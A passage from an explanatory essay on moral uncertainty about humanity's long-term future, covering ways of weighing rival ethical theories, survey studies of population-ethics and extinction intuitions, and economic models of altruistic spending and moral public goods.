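| Scaling | Safety option | Upside option |
|---|---|---|
| Same gap from extinction to best future | 0.53 | −332.7 |
| Same variance, all four outcomes equally likely | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Same variance, worst future 1% likely and the others 33% each | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Pairwise comparison | 167 | 1,667 |

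If all three views have the same gap in value between extinction and the best future, the ceiling-only view almost entirely determines the result. A 10% chance of something worth −10,000 contributes −1,000, which is far larger in magnitude than anything on the other two views.

The variance of a theory's values is their average squared distance from the mean, a measure of how spread out they are. Giving every view the same variance means dividing each view's values by their standard deviation, the square root of the variance. This requires a prior, which is a probability for each outcome before any particular choice is considered. Moorhouse and MacAskill find that the safety option comes out slightly ahead, but the two variance rows above show that the order can depend on the prior. If the prior makes the worst future less likely, the ceiling-only view's values are less spread out, so equalising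 the variances gives a 10% chance of that future more weight.

The pairwise method looks for something two views plausibly agree on. On both the unbounded and ceiling-only views, twice as much suffering is twice as bad, so Moorhouse and MacAskill assume that suffering is equally bad on both. Giving the worst future the same value on both views then means multiplying the unbounded view's figures by 10,000. The two views with ceilings rank good futures identically, so their figures can stay the same. The upside option is now worth 6,000 on the unbounded view, which easily outweighs the −999.3 on the ceiling-only view.

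One could just as reasonably assume that common-sense utopia is better than extinction by the same amount on every view. This assumption multiplies the unbounded view's figures by 8,000, and the upside option still wins, by 1,267 to 134. But if the worst future were worth −100,000 on the ceiling-only view instead of −10,000, the safety option would win on this scale and still lose on Moorhouse and MacAskill's. Whether to run a 10% risk of the worst feasible future would then depend on which of two plausible points of agreement was used.

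Moorhouse and MacAskill reject scales that fix the value of the best or worst feasible future, because that value depends on the size of the universe. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe humanity could affect was over a billion times larger than they had thought. On the unbounded view, this made the best feasible future over a billion times better. If the scale keeps that future's value at 1, the values of all other outcomes on that view shrink, so the view has less than a billionth of its former weight in choices of a known size. It would be absurd for the discovery of a larger universe to make the unbounded view irrelevant.

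Moorhouse and MacAskill tentatively conclude that, under the more plausible methods, the gap in value between extinction and the best future is larger on the unbounded view than on either of the others. This also depends on the prior. With the 1% prior in the table, the gap is slightly larger on the view with both a ceiling and a floor. They also mention a counterargument. Someone who held an unbounded view, but didn't yet know what the world was like, would want that view to have the most influence in worlds where people could create far more value than they can in this one. If so, it should have very little influence here.

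### Giving each theory an equal say

Owen Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord argue for equalising variances in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (2020), because they want theories with equal credence to have equal influence on a person's decisions.

Giving every theory the same range, from its worst option to its best, can give too much weight to an unlikely theory. Suppose someone has 1% credence that lying is absolutely wrong, and 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism on which nothing is worse than ten billion lives of agony. With equal ranges, telling a lie on the absolutist theory is as bad as causing all that agony on the utilitarian one. So this person should not lie to a murderer at the door, even to save their family. Giving the theories equal variances instead reduces the problem. The absolutist theory has a high variance because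 it puts nearly every option at one end of its range or the other. Equalising variances therefore shrinks its values relative to those of a theory on which most options lie near the middle.

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord apply the method across all the decisions a person might face. Rescaling the theories separately for each decision can lead to cycles, where someone should choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. But working across all decisions requires a prior over every option the person could ever have. They suggest using the person's credences before seeing any evidence, though hardly anyone could say what those are. They accept that this makes the method hard to use, and say they are describing what makes a choice correct rather than giving people a procedure to follow.

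They also discuss the objection that nobody can be unfair to a theory. If a theory implies that little is at stake in a decision, perhaps the values it assigns should be small. They disagree among themselves about whether giving theories an equal say has anything to do with how the theories really compare, but they think it is a sensible aim if there is no fact about how theories compare. Gustafsson, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, raises the more practical problem that both variance normalisation and the favourite-theory rule can recommend a series of choices that is worse than the opposite series according to every theory the person finds at all plausible.

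### When high stakes take over

Greaves and Ord show that as the number of lives at stake grows, maximising expected value pushes people towards whatever the total and critical-level views recommend, even if they think these views are unlikely. Suppose someone has 99% credence in the average view and 1% in the total view, assumes that both give one-person worlds the same value, and compares ten billion people at wellbeing 10 with twenty billion at wellbeing 6. On the average view, the smaller population is better by 4, or 3.96 when weighted by credence. On the total view, the larger population is better by 20 billion, or 200 million when weighted, so it has the higher expected value.

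Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord point out that the choice of scale produces this result. If the scale instead gives worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ people the same value on both views, the average view decides almost every real choice, even for someone who thinks that view is very unlikely to be right.

They also describe someone who is 99.9999% sure of utilitarianism but has 0.0001% credence that lying is wrong unless it does as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. If saving a life counts equally on both theories, this person should refuse to tell a lie that would save billions of people. In *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, Baker (2024) traces the problem to the fanaticism of expected value theory itself.

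The choice between a guaranteed common-sense utopia and the 10% gamble shows how much the scale can matter. This example uses the values in the first table and divides credence between the unbounded view and the view with both a ceiling and a floor. If both views have the same gap between extinction and the best feasible future, the guarantee is better unless credence in the unbounded view exceeds about 87.5%. If they instead have the same gap between extinction and common-sense utopia, the gamble is better once that credence exceeds about 0.09%.

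Letting high-stakes theories dominate may not settle what to do. The total view and some asymmetric views, on which suffering counts for more than happiness, are both unbounded, but they can disagree about whether a vast future would be better than extinction. Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty about the expected moral value of the long-term future*, argues that this disagreement makes it hard to assess even a single possible future.

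### Parliaments and bargains

Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, avoid putting theories on a common scale by imagining a parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to a person's credence in it. The delegates bargain and then vote, believing that each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the votes. This gives even a large majority a reason to compromise with a minority. But the person actually does whatever gets the most votes, so an option that hardly any delegates support can't win by luck.

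In their example, Kira is choosing dinner. She has 40% credence that only human welfare matters, 30% that pigs matter too but clams don't, 10% that all animals matter, and 20% that eating pork is forbidden. Her favourite theory recommends pork pie, because it is the meal she would enjoy most. Linguine with clams is the option most likely to be permissible, at 50%. Newberry and Ord think her parliament would probably choose lentil curry, because none of the delegates strongly object to it.

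Newberry and Ord's main worry is that the parliament's preferences can be circular. Suppose a third of the delegates rank the options A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Having the parliament vote once on everything the person will ever do would avoid inconsistent choices, but nobody could work out how that vote would go. They note that some such problem may be almost inevitable for an approach that avoids fanaticism, since the philosopher Nick Beckstead has shown that every approach to uncertainty is too reckless, too timid or inconsistent across choices.

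Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, replace the votes with a formula from the mathematician John Nash. It selects the option with the highest value of:

(*v*₁(A) − *d*₁)^*p*₁ × (*v*₂(A) − *d*₂)^*p*₂ × …

Here *d* is the value, on each theory, of the fallback, which is what would happen if the imagined bargainers failed to agree. An option must be at least as good as the fallback on every theory. Multiplying one theory's values by ten multiplies every option's score by the same factor, so the theories don't need a common scale.

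They do need a fallback, though, and because no real negotiation takes place, it isn't obvious what the fallback is. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, if the fallback is extinction, the formula rules out the upside option because it is far worse than extinction on the ceiling-only view, so the safety option wins. But if the fallback is the worst feasible future, both options are better than the fallback according to every view, and the upside option scores higher.

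Greaves and Cotton-Barratt are more troubled that the formula's recommendations can depend on whether decisions are considered together or separately. Suppose Jenny has to decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to help homeless people or to reduce the risk of extinction. She has equal credence in a utilitarian theory, on which the donation matters far more, and a common-sense theory, on which the killing does. If she considers both decisions together, the formula recommends letting the two people die and giving the money to reduce extinction risk, so each decision follows the theory on which it matters more. If she considers them separately, it recommends flipping a coin for each. Any way of dividing up her decisions seems arbitrary, and considering all of them at once is impractical. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that some version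 of maximising expected choiceworthiness is better.

Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest a more natural fallback for decisions about money. The person divides their resources among the theories in proportion to their credence in each, and without a deal, each share is spent as its theory recommends. Suppose Jane has equal credence in the total view and in anti-natalism, which holds that it is wrong to create people. Without a deal, half her money would pay for fertility treatment and half for contraception, and the two would cancel out. The deal is to spend all of it on malaria nets instead, which is better according to both theories.

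The same idea could apply to sharing out star systems among people's favoured projects. It helps less in deciding how much risk of extinction to accept, because humanity's survival can't be divided among theories.

### Comparing theories and comparing people

The calculations in Moorhouse and MacAskill's example would be the same if the three views were three people's preferences. To add up people's preferences, one multiplies each person's utility for an option by the weight that person gets, and sums the results:

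*w*₁ · *u*₁(A) + *w*₂ · *u*₂(A) + …

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord point out that each person's unit of utility is also arbitrary. If a preference modeller gives everyone the same gap in utility between extinction and the best future, the preferences of the person who most dreads the worst future will determine almost every decision. Other scales lead to other rankings, as they do for theories. So someone who finds comparisons between theories too arbitrary can't avoid the problem by adding up what people want instead.

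Weighing what different people want may be somewhat easier than weighing rival theories, for two reasons. First, giving people an equal say is fair to them, whereas it's unclear why anyone would owe fairness to a theory. Second, people can actually negotiate, and there is usually a fact about what will happen if they fail to agree. But these differences mainly help in finding a fair or workable decision, and they don't show how much better one future is than another.

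### Where the credences come from

Philosophers writing about moral uncertainty usually start with a person's credences in rival theories and ask how to use them. Newberry and Ord take these credences as given, and MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord assume that they are precise. Someone who can't say whether their credence in the total view is 5% or 50% may not get a single answer.

Philosophical argument is one source of credences. Greaves and Ord use the impossibility theorems this way, since a theory looks more plausible once all its rivals turn out to have serious problems too. But the theorems don't show whether the total view deserves a credence of 20% or 60%. That depends on how bad each unattractive implication seems, which is a matter of intuition.

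One could also ask experts and average their answers. Philosophers who work on these theories know the arguments best, but nobody can check their past accuracy the way one can check a weather forecaster's. They may also share intuitions because of their training, or because people with those intuitions are more likely to enter the field.

A third possibility is to count how many people hold each view. A large group can correct for the quirks of a few philosophers, but only if its members' errors are fairly independent. The long acceptance of slavery suggests that these errors often aren't independent. Most people have also never thought about whether value has a ceiling, so a researcher would have to infer their view from answers to simpler questions.

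If a theorist set credences by headcount, comparing theories could give the same ranking as adding up preferences. Suppose 30% of people want the future to go as the linear view recommends and 70% as a bounded view recommends. A theorist with credences of 30% and 70% in those views would do the same sum as someone averaging these people's preferences, provided they used the same scale. If the theorist then found a serious flaw in the bounded view, they should lower their credence in it. The rankings could then differ, because anyone adding up preferences would still have to count the 70% until those people changed their minds.

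## What do people say they want from the far future?

Psychologists have asked people about population size, suffering, extinction and ideal lives, mostly by describing simplified worlds rather than futures humanity is likely to have. Some of the answers fit an ethical theory fairly well, but others contradict each other or change with the wording of the question.

### Ways of asking

The simplest method is to ask people to rate a change to a world on a scale, for example from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better). Ratings show which changes people like, but they don't reliably show how much better people think one change is than another. Someone who gives a 6 to one extra happy person and a 7 to a million of them may still think the million are a million times as good.

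Choices between described worlds make people weigh one good thing against another, such as a larger population against a happier one.

Trade-off questions ask for an equivalence number, which is the number at which the good in a situation just makes up for the bad. For example:

> Suppose you could create a new world. In it, 100 people would suffer extremely. Everyone else would live in a kind, free and flourishing society. What is the smallest number of flourishing people for which you would create this world?

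An answer of 300 would mean that three flourishing lives make up for one life of extreme suffering. Some people will answer that no number is enough, so a group's answers may not have a meaningful average, and researchers have to use the median instead.

A deliberative poll takes longer. The organisers question a random sample of the public, give everyone balanced briefing papers, let them talk to each other and to experts, then ask the same questions again. This is probably the best way to measure informed preferences, but none of the studies described below used it, though a few told participants to think hard or gave them some training.

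Researchers also have to distinguish what people want from what they fear or expect. If someone thinks humanity will probably go extinct this century, researchers still have to ask how bad that person thinks it would be. They also can't infer from someone's dread of a new technology what future that person would like instead.

### How much happiness makes up for suffering?

*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine online experiments with 5,776 Americans. In the first, participants imagined a world of 1,000 people, some of whom always felt as if they were falling in love and the rest as if they were being tortured. They said what share of people would have to be happy for it to be better that this world existed than not. The average answer was about 75%, or three happy people for each unhappy one. Other participants gave almost the same answer when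 asked what share of each person's life would have to be happy. At that rate, 300 flourishing people would make up for the 100 who suffer in the question above.

Participants may have thought that torture is more intense than love, so the researchers asked another 278 people about mild happiness and mild suffering that were equally intense. Everyone in this imagined world would regard an hour of each as neutral overall. The average answer fell to about 61%, or roughly 1.5 to one. The most common answer was 51%, and 37% of participants said 50% or 51%, which is what a total view implies if it weighs happiness and suffering equally, but most gave suffering extra weight.

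Another of the experiments makes these ratios hard to take literally. Its 356 participants saw a scale from −100 (the worst suffering imaginable) to +100 (the best bliss imaginable), on which 1 point either way was very mild. If "extremely" means 100, "mildly" means 1, and happiness and suffering count equally, a world of extremely happy and mildly unhappy people is worth having when about 1% of them are happy, but participants asked for 62%. A world of mildly happy and extremely unhappy people needs about 99%, but participants asked for 82%. The first answer implies that a point of suffering counts about 160 times as much as a point of happiness, and the second implies that it counts about a twentieth as much. If "mildly" means 10 instead, suffering counts about 16 times as much in the first case and about half as much in the second. People did respond to intensity, but far less than the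 scale implies.

Percentages also hide extreme views. Someone who thinks it takes 1,000 happy people to make up for one unhappy person has to answer 99.9%. Averaging that with an answer of 51% gives about 75%, the same as for two people who both think the ratio is three to one.

A much smaller study found far more resistance to trade-offs. Caviola and colleagues describe a pilot by the psychologists Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman, who asked 14 people about a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain. In one version, it would also give ten others a minute of similarly intense pleasure. Everyone refused to press it. When asked how many people would have to benefit, all but one of those who saw this version said no number would be enough.

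Fourteen people are too few to show much, and pressing a button makes someone responsible for the pain. In preliminary studies, Caviola and colleagues found that people required more happiness to press a button that would create a world than to judge that world worth having. Some of the reluctance may therefore be about what it is right to do to others, rather than how good the outcome is.

The answers also fit poorly with how people judge their own lives. The blog Astral Codex Ten cites a survey in which 40% of Americans said their lives contained more happiness than suffering, 44% said the two were about even and 16% said their lives contained more suffering. If a life needs to be happy at least 60% of the time to be worth having, many of these people's lives don't meet that standard, yet only 9% wished they had never been born. The surveys used different samples and questions, but the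 gap between the standard people set and how they judge their own lives is large.

### Larger populations or happier ones?

Many philosophers find it intuitive that creating a happy person is neither good nor bad in itself, whereas creating a miserable person is bad. Most study participants seem to have disagreed. In one experiment, 157 people imagined a world with a million people whose lives were exactly neutral, and rated whether adding one person would make it better or worse. On a 7-point scale where 4 meant "equally good", the average rating was 5.06 for adding an extremely happy person and 3.08 for adding an extremely unhappy one, about equally far from the midpoint. The economist Dean Spears found something similar when he asked about a couple deciding whether to have a child. Nearly 75% of his participants thought that the child's possible happiness and possible suffering were both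 relevant, while 15% thought that only the suffering was.

Oddly, people gave suffering extra weight when judging a whole population, but not when judging the addition of one person. Caviola and colleagues suggest that people judge changes differently from finished states. Bruers (2025), in *Evaluation 1 of "Population ethical intuitions"*, a review of the experiments, lists this difference among results that seem contradictory. He is only weakly confident that people reject neutrality, because he expects their answers to depend on which other populations they could choose.

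Other experiments asked people to choose between populations, usually in scenarios with several Earth-like planets and no overpopulation. The levels in the table use the same scale from −100 to +100.

| Which is better? | Total view | Average view | Participants, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 happy people, or 10,000 equally happy | 10,000 | No difference | 10,000 |
| 1 billion happy people, or 10 billion equally happy | 10 billion | No difference | 1 billion, slightly |
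| 4,000 people at 60, or 6,000 at 40 | No difference | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| 1,000 people at 100, or 100,000 at 90 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 1,000 people at 100, or 1 billion at 50 | 1 billion | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 people at −100, or the same plus 1,000 at −90 | Without the extra people | With the extra people | With the extra people, slightly |

Neither theory matches the last column. A variable-value view, on which extra people count for less as the population grows, matches it better. Suppose a population of *n* happy people scores its average happiness times 500*n*/(*n* + 500). Then 1,000 people at 100 score about 33,000. A population of 100,000 scores about 45,000 at 90 and 35,000 at 70, and a billion people at 50 score 25,000. Participants preferred 100,000 people at 90 to 1,000 at 100, showed no clear preference when the 100,000 were at 70, and preferred 1,000 people at 100 to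 a billion at 50.

But on this formula, a population of 100,000 has more than 99% of the value that any population with the same average could have, so eight billion people would be hardly any better than a medium-sized town. Few people would accept that if asked directly, and participants could have given the same answers because they stopped paying attention to large numbers. When participants wrote down an ideal size for a happy civilisation, the median was 1.5 million, compared with the hundred billion people in common-sense utopia, although the instructions left open whether other civilisations existed. Some participants also worried about crowding, despite the instructions.

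The averages also hide a lot of disagreement. When the choice was between 1,000 people at 100 and 100,000 at 70, the answers were about as spread out as if people had picked each of the seven points on the scale equally often. So the lack of a clear average preference doesn't mean the typical participant was indifferent.

In the last row of the table, which is perhaps the strangest, participants leaned on average towards adding unhappy people if they were less unhappy than those already there. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten similarly thought it would be good to add billions of people to hell if they suffered slightly less than those already there. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, replied that this was the first person he had ever met or heard of who really had average-view intuitions. But when Caviola and colleagues asked participants directly whether it is good for unhappy people to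 come into existence if they are less unhappy than average, most said it is bad. About 35% of the participants who judged unhappy populations followed the total view on this general question and the average view in the specific choices.

Asking people to think "long and hard" moved their answers somewhat towards the total view. One explanation for favouring a higher average is that averages are easier to see than totals. In one experiment, only 47% of participants recognised that 4,000 people at happiness level 60 and 6,000 at level 40 have the same total happiness. But participants who got all the arithmetic right still preferred the higher average, so confusion can't fully explain the preference.

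### What would a perfect life contain?

Theories that rank futures by wellbeing usually treat more wellbeing as better. In *How much is enough in a perfect world*, Hornsey, Bain and colleagues asked whether people want as much of a good thing as they can get. They surveyed 2,392 people in nine places, then 5,650 people in 27 countries. Participants chose their ideal levels of health, freedom, happiness, pleasure and self-esteem on scales from 0 to 100, and wrote down their ideal IQ and lifespan.

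Most ideal levels were between 70 and 80. In the first survey, more than a third of people chose the maximum for health, but fewer than a tenth did for happiness. The average ideal IQ was about 123, where 100 is the population average. The median ideal lifespan was 90 years with normal ageing and only 120 years with a pill that gave eternal youth. Even with the pill, just 29% wanted to live forever.

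If people really want so little more than they have, common-sense utopia would satisfy most of what they want for their own lives, and the resources of other galaxies would add little. This fits a bounded view better than a linear one. But a person can want a moderate life for themselves and still think it would be better if many more people had one.

The top of the happiness scale meant having only happiness and never sadness, so an ideal of 80 also doesn't show that people want only 80% of the best possible life. Someone who thinks grief is part of loving people might choose 80 because they think that life is the best one. They would disagree with a theory that values only happiness, but not with one that also values love.

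People in places shaped by Buddhism, Confucianism, Hinduism, Jainism or Taoism chose lower levels for themselves, averaging 72 against 78 elsewhere in the second survey. Their median ideal lifespan with eternal youth was 100 years, against 150 elsewhere. The two groups showed no reliable difference overall in their ideals for society, on matters such as equality, crime and technology. In *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living*, Krys, Kostoula and colleagues (2024) reanalysed data on ideal life satisfaction from 61 countries and found that aiming for the maximum is typical of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. A preference modeller who surveyed only Americans would probably overestimate how much happiness the rest of the world wants.

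### How bad would extinction be?

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked people to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most people ranked the three in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked whether the step from 80% to everyone was worse than the step from no catastrophe to 80%. Derek Parfit thought it was much worse, because extinction also destroys the whole future, but he expected most people to disagree, and the study tested that prediction.

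He was right about most people. The table shows the share who thought the second step was worse, among those who had ranked the outcomes in the expected order. The British sample had 1,251 people and the American one had 855.

| What the question described | UK | US |
|---|---|---|
| People dying | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras dying | 44% | 35% |
| People becoming sterile | 47% | 29% |
| People dying, with a reminder to consider the long term | 50% | 39% |
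| People dying, with a utopia for any survivors' descendants | 77% | 67% |

The researchers reminded people that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe and go on to a long future. Anyone could have worked that out, so many people apparently hadn't thought about the future until they were reminded of it. Describing a utopia, by contrast, adds information. A theorist who thought the future might be miserable would also find extinction worse after learning that it would be wonderful. The jump to 77% therefore isn't a sign of inconsistency, and it suggests that many people do care about a good long-run future once they have one in mind.

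People's forecasts can also affect their answers to questions about value. In a separate sample of 183 Americans, 78% said that extinction would be bad, and those who expected a better future tended to rate extinction as worse (a correlation of 0.51). Schubert and colleagues also asked this group whether a happy person coming into existence makes the world better. The average answer was 4.45 out of 7, closer to neutral than the 5.06 that Caviola and colleagues found.

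People who work on a problem may see it very differently from the public. Among 28 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause and ranked the outcomes as expected, 86% thought the second step was worse even when utopia wasn't mentioned. Either they have thought harder about extinction, or people who already felt this way were more likely to take up the cause.

*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports surveys of Americans and Chinese people. Between 66% and 70% of each sample said that extinction in the next 100 years would be bad, and 7% to 9% said it would be good. When the researchers asked only about extinction, 63% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. But when another American sample ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth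 on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Someone who saw only the 63% figure would conclude that the public wants governments to put humanity's survival above everything else.

This wasn't because people thought extinction was very unlikely. The median estimate of its chance in the next century was 5% among American participants and 15% among Chinese participants. But they said the chance would have to be higher for preventing extinction to become the top priority, with medians of 30% and 40%, respectively. On a linear view, a far smaller risk could be enough, because so much future value is at stake.

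### Would people choose pleasure over reality?

The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they wanted. Most people seem reluctant to plug in for life, and Nozick took this as evidence that they value things other than how life feels from the inside. If so, a universe full of blissful simulated experiences would leave out something people want.

The philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the question by asking 72 American undergraduates whether they would want to leave if they learned that they were already in such a machine. About half wanted to leave if they were told nothing about their real lives or told that they were really rich artists in Monaco, but only 13% did if told that they were really in prison. If people cared mainly about reality, most should have wanted to leave. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, argues that status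 quo bias (a preference for whatever one already has) and aversion to risk may explain why people usually refuse to enter the machine.

Later classroom surveys changed the original question one step at a time. The share who chose reality fell by 16 percentage points when the question removed irrelevant worries about the machine, by another 12 points when it asked what a stranger should do, and by 12 more when neither option was the stranger's status quo.

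Leaving the machine would mean losing everyone you know, so students who chose to stay may have been attached to their friends and family rather than to the status quo. People who refuse to plug in may have the same reason. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* also discusses the expertise objection that trained philosophers' judgements about such cases deserve more weight than students'.

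Status quo bias could affect judgements about the far future too. Common-sense utopia resembles a much improved version of life today, while the best feasible future might be unrecognisable, so some of the appeal of a guaranteed common-sense utopia could come from its familiarity. One test would be to describe people who already live in the stranger future and ask respondents whether those people should give it up for common-sense utopia.

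### How far can anyone trust the answers?

People are insensitive to scale. In a 1992 study, people were willing to pay roughly the same amount to help 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. People who barely distinguish between those numbers are unlikely to value 20 billion galaxies much more than one solar system. So survey answers that seem to support a ceiling on value may only show that people can't picture the quantities.

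Coleman and colleagues tried to make the scale of extinction clearer by first asking some participants how likely a risk to a city of a million people would have to be to become the top priority. This lowered the median threshold for making extinction risk the top priority from 20% to 9.5%, but had no detectable effect on how people prioritised extinction against issues such as healthcare. Training people in expected value for 10 to 15 minutes also had no detectable effect on these priorities, although it lowered the median estimate of how likely extinction is from 12% to 5%. People's priorities may not depend much on the numbers they give, or they may depend on something the researchers didn't measure, such as a special concern for people alive now.

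Some participants misunderstand the questions. In one experiment by Caviola and colleagues, 159 of the 622 people recruited gave the wrong answer when asked how someone at 0 on the happiness scale would feel. The correct answer was "neither good nor bad", but 96 of them thought 0 meant extremely unhappy. The researchers excluded these people and report that including them gives the same pattern of results.

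Answers can also be unstable. In the first survey by Hornsey and colleagues, the median lifespan Peruvians would choose if they could stay young was 150 years. In the second, it was 500. In China, the median fell from about 200 years to 120. Different people took each survey, but every sample had more than 180 people, so changes this large would be surprising if opinions were settled.

Most people have probably never formed an opinion on such questions. In one study by Caviola and colleagues, participants who were asked about adding a person to the world could answer that the question made no sense to them or that they didn't know. Fewer than 2% did. This shows that people are willing to answer, but not that they had a view before someone asked.

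Participants in these studies were not asked whether they would want to settle space, share society with digital minds or live alongside advanced AI, nor were they offered a choice between a guaranteed utopia and a gamble on something far better. Advanced AI appears only as a possible cause of extinction. Coleman and colleagues published their results in February 2026 but collected their data between July 2022 and March 2024, so even their results can't show how recent progress in AI has changed what people want.

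Rough numbers may still be better than none, because someone deciding whether to work on preventing extinction or on preventing extreme suffering has to weigh good against bad either way. If they never write down a number, they rely on the same intuitions, but their reasoning is harder to check.

Researchers could also ask each person many trade-off questions and check whether people who give high equivalence numbers on some questions also give high numbers on the others. If they do, a person's position relative to others may be more reliable than any single answer, and could help that person decide which risks to work on. The evidence for such consistency is weak so far. When Caviola and colleagues compared people's answers to specific choices with their answers to the general question about creating people, the correlations were only 0.31 for happy populations and 0.18 for unhappy ones.

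Some decisions don't require knowing exactly how many flourishing people it takes to outweigh one person who suffers extremely. If the right ratio is 1.5, 3 or 300 to one, a future with a ratio of 1,000 to one is worth having. But some people say that no number would be enough, and a more accurate average wouldn't settle that disagreement.

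## What would people do with vastly greater resources?

Spending money on one thing means giving up another, whereas answering a survey requires no such trade-off. Economists can therefore forecast behaviour by modelling how people spend. They choose a utility function, specify how much wealth people have and how they can trade with or tax each other, and work out what everyone would buy. The same method can forecast how people would use stars and galaxies.

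### Do altruistic wants outlast selfish ones?

*Why might the future be good?* (Christiano 2013) describes two routes to a good future. In one, people who want good lives for themselves bargain with each other and end up with a world that is good to live in. In the other, altruists use their share of resources to make the world better. Christiano, who thinks that twice as many happy people are twice as good, suspects that altruists would produce most of the value even if they controlled only 1% of resources. Selfish people have little reason to create as many happy people as they could, or to ensure that later generations can enjoy life.

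An important part of the forecast is therefore how much wealth people will devote to altruistic ends. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* gives a reason for optimism: selfish wants usually run out sooner than altruistic ones. A second house adds less to someone's life than the first, but helping the thousandth stranger does as much good as helping the first.

Suppose someone's utility is √x + 0.005y, where x is what they spend on themselves and y is what they give away. An extra dollar spent on themselves is worth 1/(2√x), which falls to 0.005, the value of a dollar given away, when x reaches $10,000. With an income of $10,000 they give nothing, with $20,000 they give half, and with $1 million they give 99%, although their values are the same.

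Billionaires, the obvious test case, own about $16 trillion, which would bring in $800 billion a year at a 5% real return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or around 6% of that return. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that richer people give about the same share as others, and within rich countries may even give a smaller share. They take this as weak evidence that vastly more wealth wouldn't greatly increase the share that goes to altruism.

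This evidence is weak partly because the numbers are rough. MacAskill and Moorhouse start from an estimate that people with over $30 million gave a total of $190 billion in 2022, and assume that billionaires, who hold about a quarter of this group's wealth, gave a proportional share. Billionaires also reinvest most of their returns, so gifts may make up 20% to 50% of what they spend. A billionaire who is saving up to give everything away at 80 looks selfish until then. And if people satisfy their selfish wants only once they have a hundred billion dollars, hardly anyone has reached that point.

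Some selfish wants may never be fully satisfied. A person might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000 years, or 2,000 blissful copies of themselves twice as much as 1,000. Others might collect galaxies, build ever more shrines to themselves, or want bigger works of art than their rivals have. If the person in the example could also buy copies of themselves, and valued them at 0.01 per dollar, they would spend $2,500 on ordinary comforts and everything else on copies, so they would never give anything away, however rich they became.

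Assadi notes in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that forecasts that people will fight less as they get richer assume each extra dollar matters less and less to them. This is true of human psychology now, but it may change.

### Paying for something everyone wants a little

Even if people want private things far more than altruistic ones, they might still fund the altruistic ones together. The economist Milton Friedman observed in 1962 that people might all be willing to help relieve poverty if everyone else did. Christiano's *Moral public goods* (2020) describes a kingdom with a thousand nobles and a million peasants, where each noble is 10,000 times as rich as each peasant. Every noble would like all the nobles to give to the peasants, but none finds it worth giving alone.

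Suppose, for example, that wellbeing is the logarithm of income, and each noble cares equally about their own wellbeing and the peasants' average. A noble who gives away one peasant's income loses about 0.0001, and the peasants' average rises by only 0.000001. If all thousand nobles do this, each still loses about 0.0001, but the peasants' average rises by about 0.001.

A moral public good is something many people want to exist for moral reasons, but which each would rather others paid for. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026), by MacAskill, Tom Davidson and Mia Taylor, applies the idea to the far future. In their model, 10 billion people have $10,000 each, or $100 trillion in total. Each person's utility is:

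√x + 0.025y + 5×10⁻¹²g

Here x is what the person spends on basics such as food and shelter, y is what they spend on private projects such as simulated copies of themselves, and g is everyone's total spending on a shared good such as new civilisations full of flourishing people. Nobody cares about anyone else's basics or private projects.

If people act separately, each person spends the next dollar where it is worth most to them. A dollar for private projects is always worth 0.025, and a dollar for the shared good is worth one five-billionth as much. A dollar for basics is worth 1/(2√x), where x is the amount already spent on basics, and this falls to 0.025 at $400. Everyone therefore spends $400 on basics, $9,600 on private projects and nothing on the shared good. A dictator with the whole $100 trillion would also spend $400 on basics and the rest on private projects.

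If people can agree that everyone will contribute equally, each dollar a person pays raises $10 billion in total for the shared good, which is worth 10¹⁰ × 5×10⁻¹² = 0.05 to that person. This is twice the value of a dollar spent on private projects, so nobody funds those any more. Each person spends $100 on basics, the point at which another dollar there is also worth 0.05, and gives the remaining $9,900 to the shared good, which receives $99 trillion in total.

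Coordination makes everyone better off by their own standards. Without it, each person's utility is √400 + 0.025 × 9,600 = 260. With it, each person gets √100 = 10 from basics and 495 from the shared good, or 505 in total. But someone who keeps their own $10,000 while everyone else pays gets 260 from their own spending and almost all of the 495, or about 755, so each person wants the agreement to go ahead without them.

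Voluntary contracts may not get people to fund a shared good, even when everyone would benefit. MacAskill, Davidson and Taylor consider a contract under which each signer pays $1 only if at least 90% of people sign. Suppose there are a thousand people, and each values a dollar spent on the shared good as much as one cent spent on their private projects. If 900 people sign, the shared good receives $900, which is worth $9 to each person. But a person's signature changes whether the contract succeeds only if exactly 899 others sign. In the equilibrium they calculate, each person signs with about 89.5% probability, and the contract succeeds only about a third of the time. With 100 million people who each value a dollar spent on the shared good as much as a thousandth of a cent spent on their private projects, success would be worth $900 to each person, but its probability is about 0.001%.

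A contract that needs everyone's signature removes the incentive to hold out, but one stubborn or confused person can block it. People might also alter their minds so that they no longer cared about the shared good, and then nobody would ask them to pay. MacAskill, Davidson and Taylor therefore favour spreading power widely under a government that can tax people to fund goods they vote for.

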